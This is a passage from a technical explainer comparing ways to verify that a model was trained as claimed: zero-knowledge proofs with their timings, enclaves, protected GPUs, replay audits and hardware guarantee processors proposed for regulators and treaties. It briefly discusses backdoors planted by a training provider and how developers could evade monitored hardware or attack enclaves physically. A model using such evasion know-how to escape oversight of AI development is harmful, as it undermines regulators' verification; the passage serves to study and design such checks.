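Proving a step with zkLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one A100. Kaizen's proofs stay the same size however long the run is, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025). But each step takes 882 seconds to prove, so proving a run of a million steps would take 28 years.

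Other proof systems may be faster for small networks, but published timings differ. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL takes under a second per step for a network of 10 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports tens of seconds for a network of the same size.

A provider could save time by proving only a random sample of steps, as the VeriML system does. But proving a tenth of the steps with zkLoRA would still take about 100 times as long as the training, and the client would again probably miss a single tampered step.

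A valid proof, like GINN's certificate, doesn't show that the training data were clean. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, so their proofs cover the converted calculation rather than the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs normally use.

Liang and colleagues prove a property of the finished model, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. For 512 tokens, this takes 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. These totals are sums of separate timings for the main operations, because the researchers did not time a complete proof. The method is useful against a company that exaggerates its model's abilities. It would not help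 the traffic-sign company much, because good test scores don't rule out a backdoor.

### The options side by side

| | What the client must trust | Training covered | Added cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave and ordinary GPU | CPU maker, checking program | Every update, but only a sample of gradients | 4–15% at p = 0.1 for small language models, plus the CPUs | CPU TEE, any GPU |
| Protected GPU | CPU maker, NVIDIA, software in the virtual machine | Every step | 11–24% on eight B200s | CPU TEE, Hopper or Blackwell GPU |
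| Verde | At least one provider | Every step | At least one more full run | GPUs with reproducible software |
| ReplayAudit | The auditor | A sample of steps | 13–50% at 7 billion parameters, plus the audit | Matching GPU for the auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptography, checking program | Every proved step | About 1,000 times the step for LoRA | Large GPU for the prover |

The traffic-sign company could use any of these except a zero-knowledge proof, which would take too much computation. Its images are public, so it can share them with a second provider or an auditor. The company that has to convince a regulator of its privacy protection may not be allowed to share its users' records with an auditor, and if it owns the machine, it can attack a protected GPU's host as easily as an enclave. A zero-knowledge proof would still be convincing, but the published systems for private training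 handle only small models.

### Evidence for regulators and other states

Some researchers want to use attested hardware to show governments how a developer trained a model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report by Petrie and Aarne for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes several designs. Developers could use them to prove they had followed a regulation or an international agreement without publishing their methods.

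The quickest option is software running in a TEE on the CPUs that manage the AI chips. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the program running at the start, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor given the full logs can check them against the signatures. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing such systems in 2025.

This would require developers to give auditors detailed logs, unless both sides agreed on a program that checks the logs and signs only the result. It also proves only what happened on the monitored machines. A developer could train another model on hardware without the software, so an agreement that limits total training would also need a reliable count of the chips in use.

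Physical access is the other difficulty. Petrie and Aarne judged TEE software probably insecure against a sophisticated actor who has the machine, and the memory-bus attacks published later that year support that judgment. They think the software may be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat the system would be hard to hide. For use between states, they would add tamper-evident seals, independent sensors and intelligence work.

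Their full proposal puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that shows or responds to tampering. States would have to be able to inspect the processor's design, and the parties to the agreement would have to approve any change to its rules. Petrie and Aarne wanted such devices ready by 2027. But they estimate that new AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, so they favour parts that fit existing servers, such as a modified network card.

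Overhead may also be an obstacle. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would accept an overhead of 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from their leaders. The 11 to 13% overhead of 16-bit training on protected B200s exceeds the 5% they suggest for regulation.

The guarantee processor would not have to trust the AI chip. In one version, it would recompute the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. In another, small processors inside the memory would check a random fraction of the calculations. Both would use GINN's method, in which a slower, trusted processor spot-checks a fast, untrusted one, but the checker would be built into the hardware beside the fast processor.
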